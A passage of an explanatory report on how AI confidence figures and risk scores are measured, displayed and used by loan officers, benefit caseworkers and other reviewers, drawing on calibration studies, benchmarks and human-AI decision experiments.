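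A checker can also fail on cases unlike those it was trained on, or make the same mistakes as the model it checks. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that Jev, a commercial model built for grading and choosing, tended to make errors on the same cases as ordinary language models. Jev returns a confidence figure, but its maker gives no exact formula for it. On some test sets, Jev's error rate fell steeply as confidence rose. On a set of student essays, the error rate was about the same at every level of confidence, so the figure did not help find the errors.

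### How accurate the stated figures are

The most direct recent measurements come from ffrench-Constant and colleagues, who asked 15 models 200 unpublished questions, three times each. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, single words from well-known books, and facts a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. One volunteer answered the same questions, with internet access and a minute for each.

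| | Correct | ECE (points) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 6.9 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 8.6 | 0.103 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 77% | 6.7 | 0.117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 19.8 | 0.213 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 34.4 | 0.367 |
| Human volunteer | 71% | 5.3 | 0.105 |

Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25 percent would score about 0.188, and five of the 15 models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 was right more often than its stated confidence implied. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the test, was by far the worst calibrated. Nearly all its stated confidence levels were either close to 25 percent or between 80 and 100 percent.

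The gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy depends as much on the difficulty of the question as on the choice of model. The models that Michael and colleagues tested, mostly from 2024 and 2025, stated 88 percent confidence on average and were right 79 percent of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, so subtracting 9 points from every figure would not correct the error. In one test, a model had to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and state the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. The true probability came from official life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated 34 percent on average, but the true figure was under 10 percent. Models that reason at length before answering did better in this test, with an ECE of 3.7 points against 15 for the others.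 If difficulty has the same effect on benefit questions, a model will be underconfident about a simple income limit and overconfident about the earnings of a self-employed parent with a lodger.

On very hard questions, the gaps are still large. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* has 2,500 questions from experts in many subjects. The top model on its leaderboard, updated in September 2026, answers 55 percent correctly and has a calibration error of 39 points. The second-ranked model answers 47 percent correctly and has an error of 20 points. When the exam first appeared, the errors exceeded 80 points. This measure squares the gaps before averaging them, so it gives large gaps more weight than the ECE does.

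A model's forecasts of its own success can be further off. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50 percent chance of solving. For the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, its average forecast was 62 percent, but it solved only nine, or 10 percent. The forecasts were still useful for ranking the problems. The model solved 4 of the 17 to which it had given a chance of 75 percent or more, and 5 of the other 70. Research mathematics is much harder than most casework, so the gap in casework will not be the same size. But an agency could also find that a model's forecasts help staff decide which answers to check first, even though they are badly wrong as percentages.

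### Language models and loans

In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Juhasz and colleagues (2025) gave three small open language models 21 facts about each LendingClub loan and asked for the probability that the borrower would repay. The models' AUC was between 0.61 and 0.67, compared with 0.73 for a conventional model trained on past loans. Averaging the best language model's predictions with the conventional model's gave 0.70, worse than the conventional model alone. The study measured how well the models ranked borrowers but not their calibration, so its results do not show whether about 80 percent of borrowers repaid when a model gave an 80 percent probability.

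Nan and colleagues instead showed the model two descriptions of a borrower that differed in one fact and asked for the probability of default in each case. They repeated this for every fact to find how much each one contributes. The method adds the contributions to a starting value and converts the sum into a probability, as logistic regression does. It reached an AUC of about 0.65 with both GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The starting value shifts every percentage up or down without changing the ranking, and Nan and colleagues suggest taking it from historical statistics or experts. The lender therefore still needs its own repayment records to get the percentages right. Half of the 300 test loans had defaulted, so percentages that fitted this sample would greatly overstate the risk in an ordinary portfolio. Newer models may rank borrowers better, but the lender would still need to test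 them on its own loans.

Lenders can also leave the score to a credit model and have a language model explain it. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built such a system on data from 32,581 loan applications. The credit model ranked applicants very well, though its probabilities had a calibration error of 11.7 points. A small language model received the four main factors behind each score and wrote two or three sentences about them. In one case the researchers checked, it described three of the four factors as raising the risk when they had lowered it. This is a single case with a small, old model, so it doesn't show how often such explanations fail. AlMarri and colleagues found a related mismatch in which one model's explanation described more debt relative to income as making repayment less likely, yet high debt ratios raised its own estimates of repayment.

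Pratama and Tseng argue that fluent writing makes a wrong explanation more persuasive than the correct one, but they did not test this on readers. They cite research in which people preferred explanations written by language models to tables of factors, which doesn't show that people trusted those explanations too much. A lender can measure the effect on its own staff by showing them short and long versions of the same answers, some of which are wrong. If staff rate the answers as more likely to be right in the long version, the extra length is misleading them.

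### Why 77 percent on a benchmark is not 77 percent for a claimant

The best-known measurement for benefits is Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, which has 459 questions about SNAP. The published scores count 230 of them. The tested model can search the web and ask follow-up questions. One language model plays the claimant, and another grades the answers against criteria that policy experts have validated. On 12 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 76.93 percent, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 74.90 percent.

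The score is the share of criteria met, not the share of questions answered correctly. Each question has about seven criteria, so the same score can reflect very different shares of answers that meet all of them. If a model met each criterion independently with a probability of 77 percent, only 0.77⁷, or 16 percent, of its answers would meet all seven. If its failures were all concentrated in the same answers, 77 percent of answers would. The score also counts every criterion equally, although a mistake about office hours does much less harm than one about eligibility.

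Results also vary by topic. In the original study of June 2026, the models averaged 55 percent on questions about income and 66 percent on student eligibility. Across all topics, the range was 41 to 86 percent, but the highest and lowest figures are each based on only two or three questions. Vals AI found that models did worst on questions that depend on a state or local office's procedures, recently changed rules, or the interaction of several rules.

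How an agency uses the model matters even more. In June, models scored 28 percent on average when they had to answer immediately without searching, and 58 percent when they could search and ask questions. Claude Opus 5 worked for about 30 minutes on each test. A tool that answers a caseworker in ten seconds may do much worse than the same model does on the leaderboard.

The grading also adds some error. In a trial, the grading model agreed with experts on 80.6 percent of the criteria. The experts agreed with only 33 of its 48 decisions to fail an answer on a criterion. It was too strict more often than too lenient, so the published scores may be slightly low.

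If a language model stated its exact average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, its right and wrong answers would get the same percentage. A credit model that gives every borrower the base rate has the same flaw. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this problem in language models.

In one of the benchmark's published conversations, a claimant in Missouri asks how long unused benefits stay on the card after eligibility ends. The model answers that federal rules allow two ways of counting the nine months and that it could not find out which one Missouri uses. It advises the claimant to plan for the stricter rule, which is the one the grading criteria give for Missouri. The answer met three of five criteria. The statement about Missouri is more useful to a caseworker than "60 percent" would be, because it identifies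 the one fact to look up.

### What to test before showing the figure

An agency first has to decide what counts as a right answer, for example one that an experienced colleague would give with the policy manual open. It should then test the tool on real questions from its caseworkers, with the same model version, instructions and documents that staff will use. Experts should mark the answers without seeing the stated confidence. The agency can then compare the stated confidence with the share of answers that were right, at each confidence level and separately for difficult topics and for groups such as self-employed claimants. As with audited cases, it needs about 250 answers given with 80 percent confidence to test that figure closely. It should also check that right answers get higher confidence figures than wrong ones.

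*SNAP scenarios*, by Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, offers agencies a ready-made set of questions. The researchers keep another 270 questions unpublished and supply them on request, because a model may have seen published questions and answers during training. The set is a good start, but it cannot replace questions about the agency's local procedures.

To check a language model's stated probabilities, a lender needs repayment outcomes, which it won't have for applicants it refused. It should also compare the model's figures with those of its existing credit model. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) offers an additional check that doesn't require waiting for repayment outcomes. It generates memos about invented companies whose exact probability of default is known. In one memo, the only information is that the company is in healthcare and the economy is shrinking, and the correct probability is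 12.3 percent. A lender can therefore test a single figure instead of a group average, but good results in an invented economy do not show that a model is accurate about the lender's customers.

Both organisations should also check what changes the figure. Asking again, rewording the question or changing the application number should hardly affect it, but relevant changes should. For example, if a tester enters a wage that does not match the pay stub, the model should flag the conflict or at least report lower confidence. If it still reports 95 percent, the figure will not help a caseworker catch typing errors. The model's probabilities of repayment and default should also add up to 100 percent.

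A supplier can replace the model behind a tool without changing anything on the screen. The agency or lender therefore has to repeat these tests for each new version, and should hide the percentage until it has the results.

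## Ways of showing confidence to the reviewer

Once an organisation has tested its percentages, it has to decide what the reviewer will see. The same prediction can appear in at least six forms. The table shows them for an applicant with an 80 percent chance of repaying, at a bank that approves applicants with a chance of 90 percent or more.

| Format | What the loan officer sees | How it can mislead |
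|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "80% likely to repay" | It sounds like a reason to approve |
| Frequency | "20 of 100 such applicants did not repay" | It suggests that someone counted 100 people, even if a model calculated the figure |
| Verbal label | "Likely to repay" | Readers attach different numbers to "likely" |
| Colour band | Green | It makes 77 and 99 percent look the same, and 75 and 77 percent look different |
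| Range | "76 to 84%" | It can make the prediction look more trustworthy than a bare figure |
| Above-or-below signal | "Below the 90% threshold" | It hides whether the applicant missed by 1 point or by 40 |

### Percentages and counts

Showing the reviewer a percentage usually helps a little. In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023) asked 201 people to identify plants and animals in 32 photographs. An image-recognition model ranked the possible names for each photograph. About half the participants also saw a probability for every name, as a number and a coloured bar. Those who saw the probabilities were right 57 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for those who saw only the ranking. They were hardly more confident, so their confidence matched their accuracy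 better. But someone who always picked the model's first suggestion would have scored 59 percent.

Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, studied 445 people without special expertise, some of whom judged applicants from the German Credit data. Here too, those who saw a prediction with its uncertainty were slightly more accurate than those who saw only the prediction, and they took no longer. Again, very few (7 of 148) did better than the model. The gain in accuracy may be smaller in practice, because the researchers had used the true outcomes to check that the uncertainty figures were informative, which a lender cannot do for a new applicant.

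Showing reviewers a confidence percentage sometimes makes little difference. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) cites an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which the model's confidence had little effect on how much people relied on it when they also knew its overall accuracy.

Counts are easier to understand than percentages when a reader has to combine several rates. An agency could describe the fraud check from the earlier example by saying that 5 percent of claims are wrong, and that the check catches 80 percent of wrong claims and clears 80 percent of correct ones. Few caseworkers could work out from these percentages how many of the flagged claims are wrong. The agency could instead say that the check flags 230 of every 1,000 claims, and that 40 of those 230 claims are wrong. Psychologists call such counts natural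 frequencies, because they preserve the base rate.

The best-known evidence for using counts instead of percentages comes from medicine. In 2007 the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and co-authors reported on 160 gynaecologists who had to say how likely a woman with a positive mammogram was to have breast cancer. When given percentages, 21 percent chose the right answer. After a training session on turning the percentages into counts, 87 percent did. The session taught a method as well as changing the format, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the counts alone.

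A credit model's prediction has already combined the rates, so rewriting 80 percent as "80 of 100" saves the loan officer no calculation. Markus and colleagues describe the evidence that frequencies work better than probabilities as inconclusive. But a count that uses the real number of cases shows how much evidence is behind the figure. The loan officer can see from "8 of 10 similar borrowers repaid" how little the bank knows about the beekeeper, and from "3,200 of 4,000" that the other applicant's figure has a solid basis. Converting both to "80 of 100" removes the difference. If the 80 percent is only a language model's statement of how sure it is, the figure should not appear as a count, because nobody has counted anything.

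A count should also give both outcomes. "20 did not repay" and "80 repaid" contain the same information, but a loan officer who reads only one of them may think mainly about defaults or mainly about good customers.

### Words and colours

Readers take words such as "likely" to mean very different probabilities, even though the words seem easier than numbers. In 1951 American intelligence analysts reported that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on this wording what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. Similarly, one loan officer could read "likely to repay" as 60 percent and another as 95 percent. If approval required a 90 percent chance of repayment, they would make opposite decisions.

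A bank can define each confidence label, for example by using "likely" only for 70 to 90 percent, and print the number next to it. Vasudevanallur Subramanian and colleagues cite evidence that combining words, numbers and pictures can improve accuracy. But a defined label can still be poor advice, because "likely to repay" can correctly describe an applicant whose chance of repaying is below the bank's threshold for approval.

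Colours have the same problem, and they also suggest what to do. In the photograph experiment, the bars were green above 75 percent, yellow from 51 to 75, orange from 26 to 50 and red below that. If a bank used these bands, an applicant with an 80 percent chance of repaying would appear in green, next to a recommendation to refuse. Reviewers may also not know what the colour refers to. If the system predicts a default with high confidence, the bar could be green to show the confidence or red to show the applicant's risk.

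Markus and colleagues compared colours with numbers in an experiment with 104 people, about half of them students. The participants played customer service staff at a company that sells Wi-Fi adapters and had to choose the right reply to each of ten emails. An AI system ranked eight possible replies. One group saw a decimal beside each reply, and the other saw a traffic light. For two of the emails, the system ranked a wrong reply first and the right one second.

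| | First choice (wrong) | Second choice (right) | Correct with numbers | Correct with colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email 6 | 0.50, yellow | 0.24, red | 51 of 53 (96%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| Email 9 | 0.57, yellow | 0.43, yellow | 35 of 53 (66%) | 45 of 51 (88%) |

Numbers worked better for email 6 and colours for email 9, probably because of where the boundaries between the colours fell. In email 6 the right reply was red, which probably put people off it. In email 9 both replies were yellow, so people who saw colours had to compare the texts themselves, while those who saw numbers could follow the higher one. Two emails are too few for a general conclusion, and the wording of each email may also have mattered. Numbers also worked better for a third email, for which the system was right, and the researchers could not explain why. The colours did not make the work feel easier.

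A bank that uses colours should therefore at least put a boundary between two colours at its own threshold. Otherwise applicants just above and just below it will look alike, and the display matters most in those cases.

### Ranges and curves

With a range, the beekeeper's 80 percent would appear as "49 to 94 percent" and the other applicant's as "79 to 81", so the loan officer could see which estimate is less certain. Experiments with displays of uncertainty have had mixed results. *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (McGrath, Mehta and colleagues, 2020) cites a game in which players used a snow forecast to decide when to salt roads. Error bars increased their profit, but explicit probabilities did not increase it further. In another experiment the paper cites, about catching a bus, people improved over time with every display tested, and a display made of dots gave the most consistent results.

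In a second experiment, Marusich and colleagues compared four displays with 600 people. Some participants saw a single probability and others saw a spread of probabilities, drawn either as a needle or as a set of dots. The researchers produced the spread by slightly altering each case 100 times and recording the model's answers. They expected the spread to help, and the dots to work best because they show which values are more common. Neither the spread nor the dots noticeably affected accuracy, how well people judged their own answers, or how long they took. The spread measured the model's sensitivity to small changes in a case, unlike the beekeeper's range, which reflects the small number of comparable borrowers.

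Showing a model's uncertainty can even make people follow the model more closely. McGrath and colleagues asked 95 people to estimate the monthly rents of apartments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from each apartment's size and number of bedrooms. After a first guess, each person saw a model's estimate and could revise the guess. One group saw only the estimate. The others also saw a curve showing the probability the model assigned to each rent. Depending on the group, the curve was narrow, wide, lopsided or two-peaked.

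All the curves moved people closer to the model's estimate than the estimate did on its own. This is reasonable for a narrow curve, but the curve with two peaks indicated that the rent was probably well above or well below the marked average. The researchers had drawn the curves by hand and treated the model's estimate as the true rent, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have followed a wrong estimate. But it does show that a bank cannot assume loan officers will treat a wide range as a warning, and has to check whether they look more closely at such cases.

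### Above or below a threshold

The simplest display shows the reviewer only whether the score is above or below a threshold. Lenders already use something similar in the underwriting systems run by the US mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which put each application in a category such as "Approve/Eligible" or "Refer". The lender must still check the borrower's documents and make the decision.

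Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested this kind of signal on 149 loan officers, underwriters and processors in the United States, who had an average of 12 years of experience. The participants judged real applications to the lender Home Credit for which the outcome was known. Each application showed the loan amount, the regular payment, the applicant's age, income and time in the current job, and three credit scores.

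The researchers had trained a model with an AUC of 0.79 on the records of 300,000 Home Credit borrowers. The model used all the information the specialists could see, and more. After ten practice decisions, every specialist made ten decisions in each of five conditions, in random order. In one condition they saw only the application, and in another they also saw the model's probability of repayment, from 0 to 100. In the other three they saw a yes or no for whether the model's score was above 30, 50 or 70 percent, with one threshold per condition.

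The specialist earned 10 cents for each correct decision, whether approving someone who repaid on time or refusing someone who did not. Because both paid the same, approval was the better choice when the chance of repayment was above 50 percent. Dreyfuss and Hoong therefore expected the signal to work best at that threshold, a prediction they registered before the experiment.

| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
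|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| The model's probability | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30 percent | 68.8% |
| **Above or below 50 percent** | **73.8%** |
| Above or below 70 percent | 66.6% |

The 50 percent signal was 4 points better than the full probability and 6 points better than the application alone. The applications were assigned at random, so some conditions may have had slightly easier ones, and adjusting for this reduced the advantages to 2.9 and 5.7 points. With the 50 percent signal, the specialists also took 43 seconds per application, about 3 seconds less than with the full probability. Neither the full probability nor the signals at 30 and 70 percent gave a statistically significant improvement over the application alone.

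All of these results are modest compared with what two simple rules would have achieved. Approving every applicant would have been right 66 percent of the time, and following the model with a 50 percent cutoff would have been right 82 percent of the time. Even with the best display, the specialists lowered their accuracy by 8 percentage points when they departed from the model.

The specialists' preferences were a poor guide to the best display. When they could choose, 69 wanted the probability, 45 wanted a yes-or-no signal and 35 wanted no help. Many chose a threshold above 50 percent when asked to set it for the signal themselves.

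### Why less information helped

A perfectly rational loan officer can't do worse with the full probability than with a yes or no, because the probability contains the answer to the yes-or-no question. The specialists did worse because they gave too much weight to their own reading of the application and too little to the model.

Suppose a loan officer reads an application and puts the chance of repayment at 35 percent. The model, which uses the same facts and more, puts it at 55 percent. The officer should follow the model and approve, but instead averages the two figures, gets 45 percent, and refuses. Now suppose the officer learns only that the score is above 50, and knows that applicants above 50 have an average chance of about 80 percent. The average of 35 and 80 is 57.5, so the officer approves. Showing only that the score is above 50 groups a borderline applicant with much safer ones,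 which makes the evidence for approval look stronger.

The grouping also causes some wrong decisions. If the officer's own estimate is 10 percent and the model's is 95, the average is 52.5 and the officer approves. With the signal, the average is only 45, and the officer refuses an excellent applicant. The signal helps overall if it improves more decisions than it harms, as it did in the experiment.

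The specialists' decisions fit this explanation. With the 50 percent signal, they tended to follow the model when their own estimate was between about 40 and 90 percent. Below that range they usually refused whatever the signal, and above it they usually approved. Most of the improvement came from approving people whom the specialists might otherwise have refused and who went on to repay, especially when the specialists' own estimate was near the middle. A separate test measured how much weight each specialist gave to information from an algorithm. Specialists who gave it too little weight gained more from the signal.

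The cut-off for showing a yes or a no has to suit the decision. If it is set at 30 percent, an applicant with a 40 percent chance of repaying gets a yes, which encourages an approval that is wrong more often than right. A 70 percent cut-off gives a no to an applicant who has a 60 percent chance of repaying. A bank that chose a round number because it looked sensible could therefore give its reviewers a signal that helps them no more than having none.

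The benefit also varied widely between people. The 50 percent signal raised men's accuracy by 9.5 points and women's by 2.6, although both had been about equally accurate without it. Less experienced specialists were 8 points behind the others when they worked alone, and the signal closed about half of that gap. Dreyfuss and Hoong calculate that giving each specialist the most suitable threshold would add another 2.5 points, but this prediction comes from a statistical model based on only ten decisions per person in each condition.

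### How far the result applies to real lending

The specialists had no useful information that the model lacked, so the best they could do was copy the model's answers. The experiment in effect measured how much each display increased copying. A real loan officer may know that the applicant has just signed a permanent contract, or that a recorded default belongs to someone else. A signal that makes officers follow the model more often would also make them follow it when they have good reason not to.

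The two errors also cost the same in the experiment. In the earlier bank example, a default cost nine times as much as a repaid loan earned, so one more default would cancel out the earnings from nine good loans. The most obvious adaptation is to set the cut-off at the threshold implied by the bank's own costs, which is 90 percent in that example. Dreyfuss and Hoong's theory supports this, but they tested only equal costs. About a third of the borrowers in their pool had not repaid on time, far more than among German instalment loans. Every specialist was also told the base rate, the model's past performance and what the signal meant, so the experiment can't show how staff would use a yes or no without that information.

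A second large experiment did not find that a coarser signal helped. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, paid about 2,000 people online to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. The language model GPT-4o supplied a probability for each statement, which the researchers recalibrated. Participants were right 72.3 percent of the time when they saw the full probability and 68.9 percent when they saw no probability for the individual statement. Simplifying the probability to three levels made no real difference, with 72.5 percent of answers right. The paper calls the three-level version a stoplight, but participants saw the average probability for each level (24, 57 or 81 percent) instead of a colour.

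These participants could look things up, while GPT-4o had no internet access. When the model gave a statement a 50 percent chance of being true, they were right 62 percent of the time, so they had found information the model lacked. They too underused the model when it was confident, mainly because they overestimated how good their own information was.

The figures from the first stage of this research show why three levels were enough. People were right about 73 percent of the time on statements at 24 percent, 64 percent of the time at 57, and 79 percent of the time at 81. If an organisation merged equal numbers of statements at 24 and 81 percent and showed the average, about 53 percent, for all of them, people's accuracy would fall from 76 percent, the average of 73 and 79, to about 63. Merging statements within one level hardly changes accuracy, because accuracy there rises or falls nearly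 in a straight line. A display can therefore leave out fine differences as long as it keeps confident predictions separate from doubtful ones.

The two experiments used different tasks, people and numbers of confidence levels, so it isn't certain why their results differ. The most plausible reason is that the reviewers differed in how much information they could add. A loan officer who has only the application file is in much the same position as Dreyfuss and Hoong's specialists, so a clear signal at the right threshold is a sensible choice. A caseworker who can phone the claimant is more like the fact-checkers and needs to know which cases are doubtful.

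An organisation whose staff underuse the model might exaggerate its percentages, for example by showing 70 percent as 85. Agarwal and colleagues consider this option and warn that its benefit may wear off once people learn the figures are wrong. Exaggeration would also make the stated confidence useless to anyone who later has to explain or check a decision.

### A confidence statement for a loan and a benefit claim

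The following statement combines the formats that seem most useful. The loan is the 6,000-euro instalment loan from the earlier example. The benefit claim is a SNAP application from a person living alone, in which a language model has flagged a mismatch between the recorded income and the pay stub. The case counts are invented.

| Element | Loan | SNAP claim | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Refuse: below the bank's threshold | Check the income before deciding | Tested for loans |
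| Event | Repays over three years without falling 90 days behind | The recorded monthly income is wrong | Proposal |
| Comparison group | Customers with the same score, approved in 2021 and 2022 when the threshold was lower | The last 200 flags of this kind that staff followed to the end | Proposal |
| Count | 320 of 400 repaid, 80 did not | 150 of 200 were real errors, 50 were not | Tested, inconclusive |
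| Range | 76 to 84 percent | 69 to 81 percent | Tested, mixed results |
| Distance from the threshold | 10 points below 90 percent, and the whole range is below it | Recorded income of $1,967 is $238 above the limit; the pay stub's $1,697 is $32 below it | Proposal |
| Missing data | Type of job contract; outcomes of refused applicants with this score | Income from any other job | Proposal |
| Cost of each error | A default costs the bank 5,400 euros; refusing a good customer costs it 600 and leaves the applicant without the loan | A wrong refusal takes food money from someone entitled to it; a wrong approval is an overpayment | Proposal |

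The loan column shows that four out of five such customers repaid, and that the bank refuses the loan because of the money it loses on the fifth. The loan officer can also see that the figure comes from customers approved some years ago, so it may be out of date.

In the SNAP column, 75 percent is the chance that the recorded income is wrong, not the chance that the claimant is ineligible. If the pay stub is right, the claimant's income is below the limit. The caseworker can see from the two dollar amounts why the check matters, and from the missing data what to ask about. The column gives no probability of eligibility because the caseworker can establish the income and apply the rule.

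The status column describes each element on its own. Dreyfuss and Hoong tested a signal at a threshold, but only with equal costs and with reviewers who had no extra information. Marusich and colleagues tested a different kind of range and found no gain, although error bars helped in the road-salting game. The elements marked as proposals are based on how people can misread a bare percentage. We can reasonably expect naming the event to prevent one kind of mistake and listing missing data to prevent another, but none of the experiments described here tested either.

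Reviewers could also make worse decisions with the whole statement than with its first line alone. The whole statement takes longer to read, and the loan specialists decided faster and more accurately with less information. The recommendation should therefore come first, followed by the missing data, which the reviewer can act on. The rest can be hidden behind a button, as the background information was in Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment.

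An organisation can test the confidence statement on its own staff, using old cases whose outcomes it knows. It gives each reviewer some cases with the full statement and others with only the recommendation, in random order, and compares the decisions. The set should include cases where the system was wrong and the file or a phone call would have revealed it, since a display that merely makes people agree with the system will do badly on those. The organisation should count the errors and add up their cost. To reliably detect a difference of 4 percentage points in accuracy, it needs about 2,000 decisions with each version, and more if a few reviewers make most of them.

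## What reviewers do with a system's output

A loan officer can make two opposite mistakes with a system's recommendation. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. For example, an officer may follow a recommendation to refuse a loan even though a pay slip in the file contradicts the income the system used. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount a system after seeing it make mistakes, even though it is still more accurate than the person who decides instead. An officer may be showing this aversion if they have ignored the system ever since one approved customer defaulted within months.

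Laboratory experiments have found that people sometimes resist advice from algorithms and sometimes favor it. Lee and colleagues credit Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey with describing the resistance, called algorithm aversion, in 2015 in their review of this research. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore found nearly the reverse, that lay people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to equivalent advice from a person. Loan officers and caseworkers differ from most laboratory participants because they have training, a file to read and accountability for the decision.

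### Why agreement proves little

An organisation can easily count how often its staff follow the system, but a high figure can look like automation bias even when staff would have made many of the same decisions alone. Suppose a bank's loan officers, working alone, decide 80 of 100 applications correctly. The system also gets 80 right, and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. Both decide 64 applications correctly and 4 incorrectly, so they agree on 68 before the officers see any recommendation. Of the other 32, the officers get 16 right and the system gets the other 16 right.

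The bank then starts showing the recommendation, and agreement rises to 90. The officers have changed 22 decisions, but the count does not identify which ones.

| | Officers' mistakes corrected | Correct decisions given up | Agreement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 16 | 6 | 90 | 90 |
| Bank B | 6 | 16 | 90 | 70 |

The system helps at bank A and does harm at bank B, even though officers agree with it equally often at both. In practice, officers and systems use much of the same information in each file, so they would probably agree on more than 68 cases even if the system didn't influence the officers.

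To tell the two banks apart, someone has to know the correct decisions and what the officers would have decided without the recommendation. Researchers usually estimate what officers would have decided by randomly withholding the output from some reviewers or cases. Even then, the 16 correct decisions that bank B's officers abandoned are evidence of automation bias only if the officers had some reason to doubt the recommendation.

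### Caseworkers with a chatbot

In 2025 Gosciak and colleagues gave 125 nonprofit caseworkers in Los Angeles 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP. These caseworkers advise applicants but do not decide claims. The questions were hard because the researchers based them on errors that auditors find in real cases, and they asked the caseworkers not to look anything up. A control group of 31 answered alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. The researchers prepared these suggestions in advance and varied the share that were right, from 53 percent for some caseworkers to 100 percent for others.

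The control group got 49 percent right. Caseworkers got 57 percent right with the least accurate chatbots (53 to 73 percent accurate), 73 percent with chatbots that were 80 to 93 percent accurate, and 76 percent with the most accurate ones (96 to 100 percent), which was 27 points above the control group.

Those averages don't show the damage done by wrong suggestions. For 35 questions, the researchers had both a right suggestion and a plausible wrong one, so they could compare how people answered with each.

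| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Chatbot accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

The last column follows from the others. On easy questions, a right suggestion raises accuracy by about 10 points and a wrong one lowers it by about 45, so the chatbot has to be right more than four times in five to do more good than harm. On hard questions, caseworkers' accuracy was already low, so even a chatbot that is often wrong helps.

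Gosciak and colleagues describe the fall in accuracy on easy questions, from 75 to 30 percent, as about two thirds, though it is closer to 60 percent. Its exact size is uncertain because there were only four easy questions, but accuracy fell similarly on the 11 medium questions. This is good evidence of automation bias, because most caseworkers knew the answers to the easy questions when they weren't shown a wrong suggestion. On the hard questions, however, caseworkers without help did about as well as someone guessing, so those who accepted a wrong suggestion had little evidence against it.

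The same group also underused good suggestions. On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still answered only 65 percent correctly. Caseworkers' accuracy began to lag behind the chatbot's once the chatbot was right about 80 percent of the time, roughly the level of a real tool built for them. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "AI underreliance plateau" and suspect a lack of trust. Dislike of chatbots probably isn't the cause, since only 10 percent of participants had a negative view of them.

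Caseworkers reported following about 70 percent of suggestions, and this share did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. Their estimates of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match), so they trusted a bad chatbot too much and a good one too little. If an agency told them to trust the chatbot more, they would reject fewer right suggestions but accept more wrong ones. They needed a way to tell the two apart, such as the policy manual they could have checked at work, but the experiment didn't provide one.

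### Admissions officers and two scores

A university can't deliberately show its admissions officers misleading scores for real applicants, so Lee and colleagues used model multiplicity instead. In the 2022 admissions round at a selective US university, they randomly chose which of two similarly accurate models would supply the score officers saw for each of 19,545 applications. The scores ran from 1 to 10, and the two models' scores differed for 73.2 percent of applicants.

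If officers follow the score, applicants should do better when chance shows the higher of their two scores. Showing it raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33. The 95 percent confidence interval is

0.42 ± 1.96 × 0.33,

or from about −0.2 to 1.1 points. Because the interval includes zero, the experiment gives little evidence that the choice of score mattered. But the university admitted only about 4 percent of the applicants on whom the models disagreed. An effect of 1 point, which the interval still allows, would raise their chances by a quarter. That would matter a great deal to an applicant, even though it looks small as a number of points.

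Further checks also suggest that any effect was small. If officers were following the scores, the effect should have grown steadily as the gap between the two scores widened, but it did not. There was also no clear effect among the applicants with the best chances of admission, who had a 9 or 10 from at least one model.

These data also show that agreement with a system can be misleading evidence of deference to it. The admission rate rose with every step of the displayed score, but the random draw makes it unlikely that officers deferred to the system. Strong applications got high scores from the models and offers from the officers, mostly for the same reasons.

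The officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have taken it seriously but treated a difference of a step or two as unimportant. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, and no score led to an automatic offer or rejection. A bank whose screen displays "refuse" puts far more pressure on its staff, so the result does not show that loan officers would be equally unaffected.

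### Child protection teams

When someone in the United States reports suspected child abuse or neglect, a local agency decides within a day or so whether to send an investigator. Several agencies use a tool that rates, from 1 to 20, the risk that the agency will remove the child from home within two years. The Colorado tools described here compute the score from past records and do not use the new report.

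*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. The meetings covered 207 reports, and only randomly selected teams could see the risk score. Those teams discussed the report and reached a view before opening the score.

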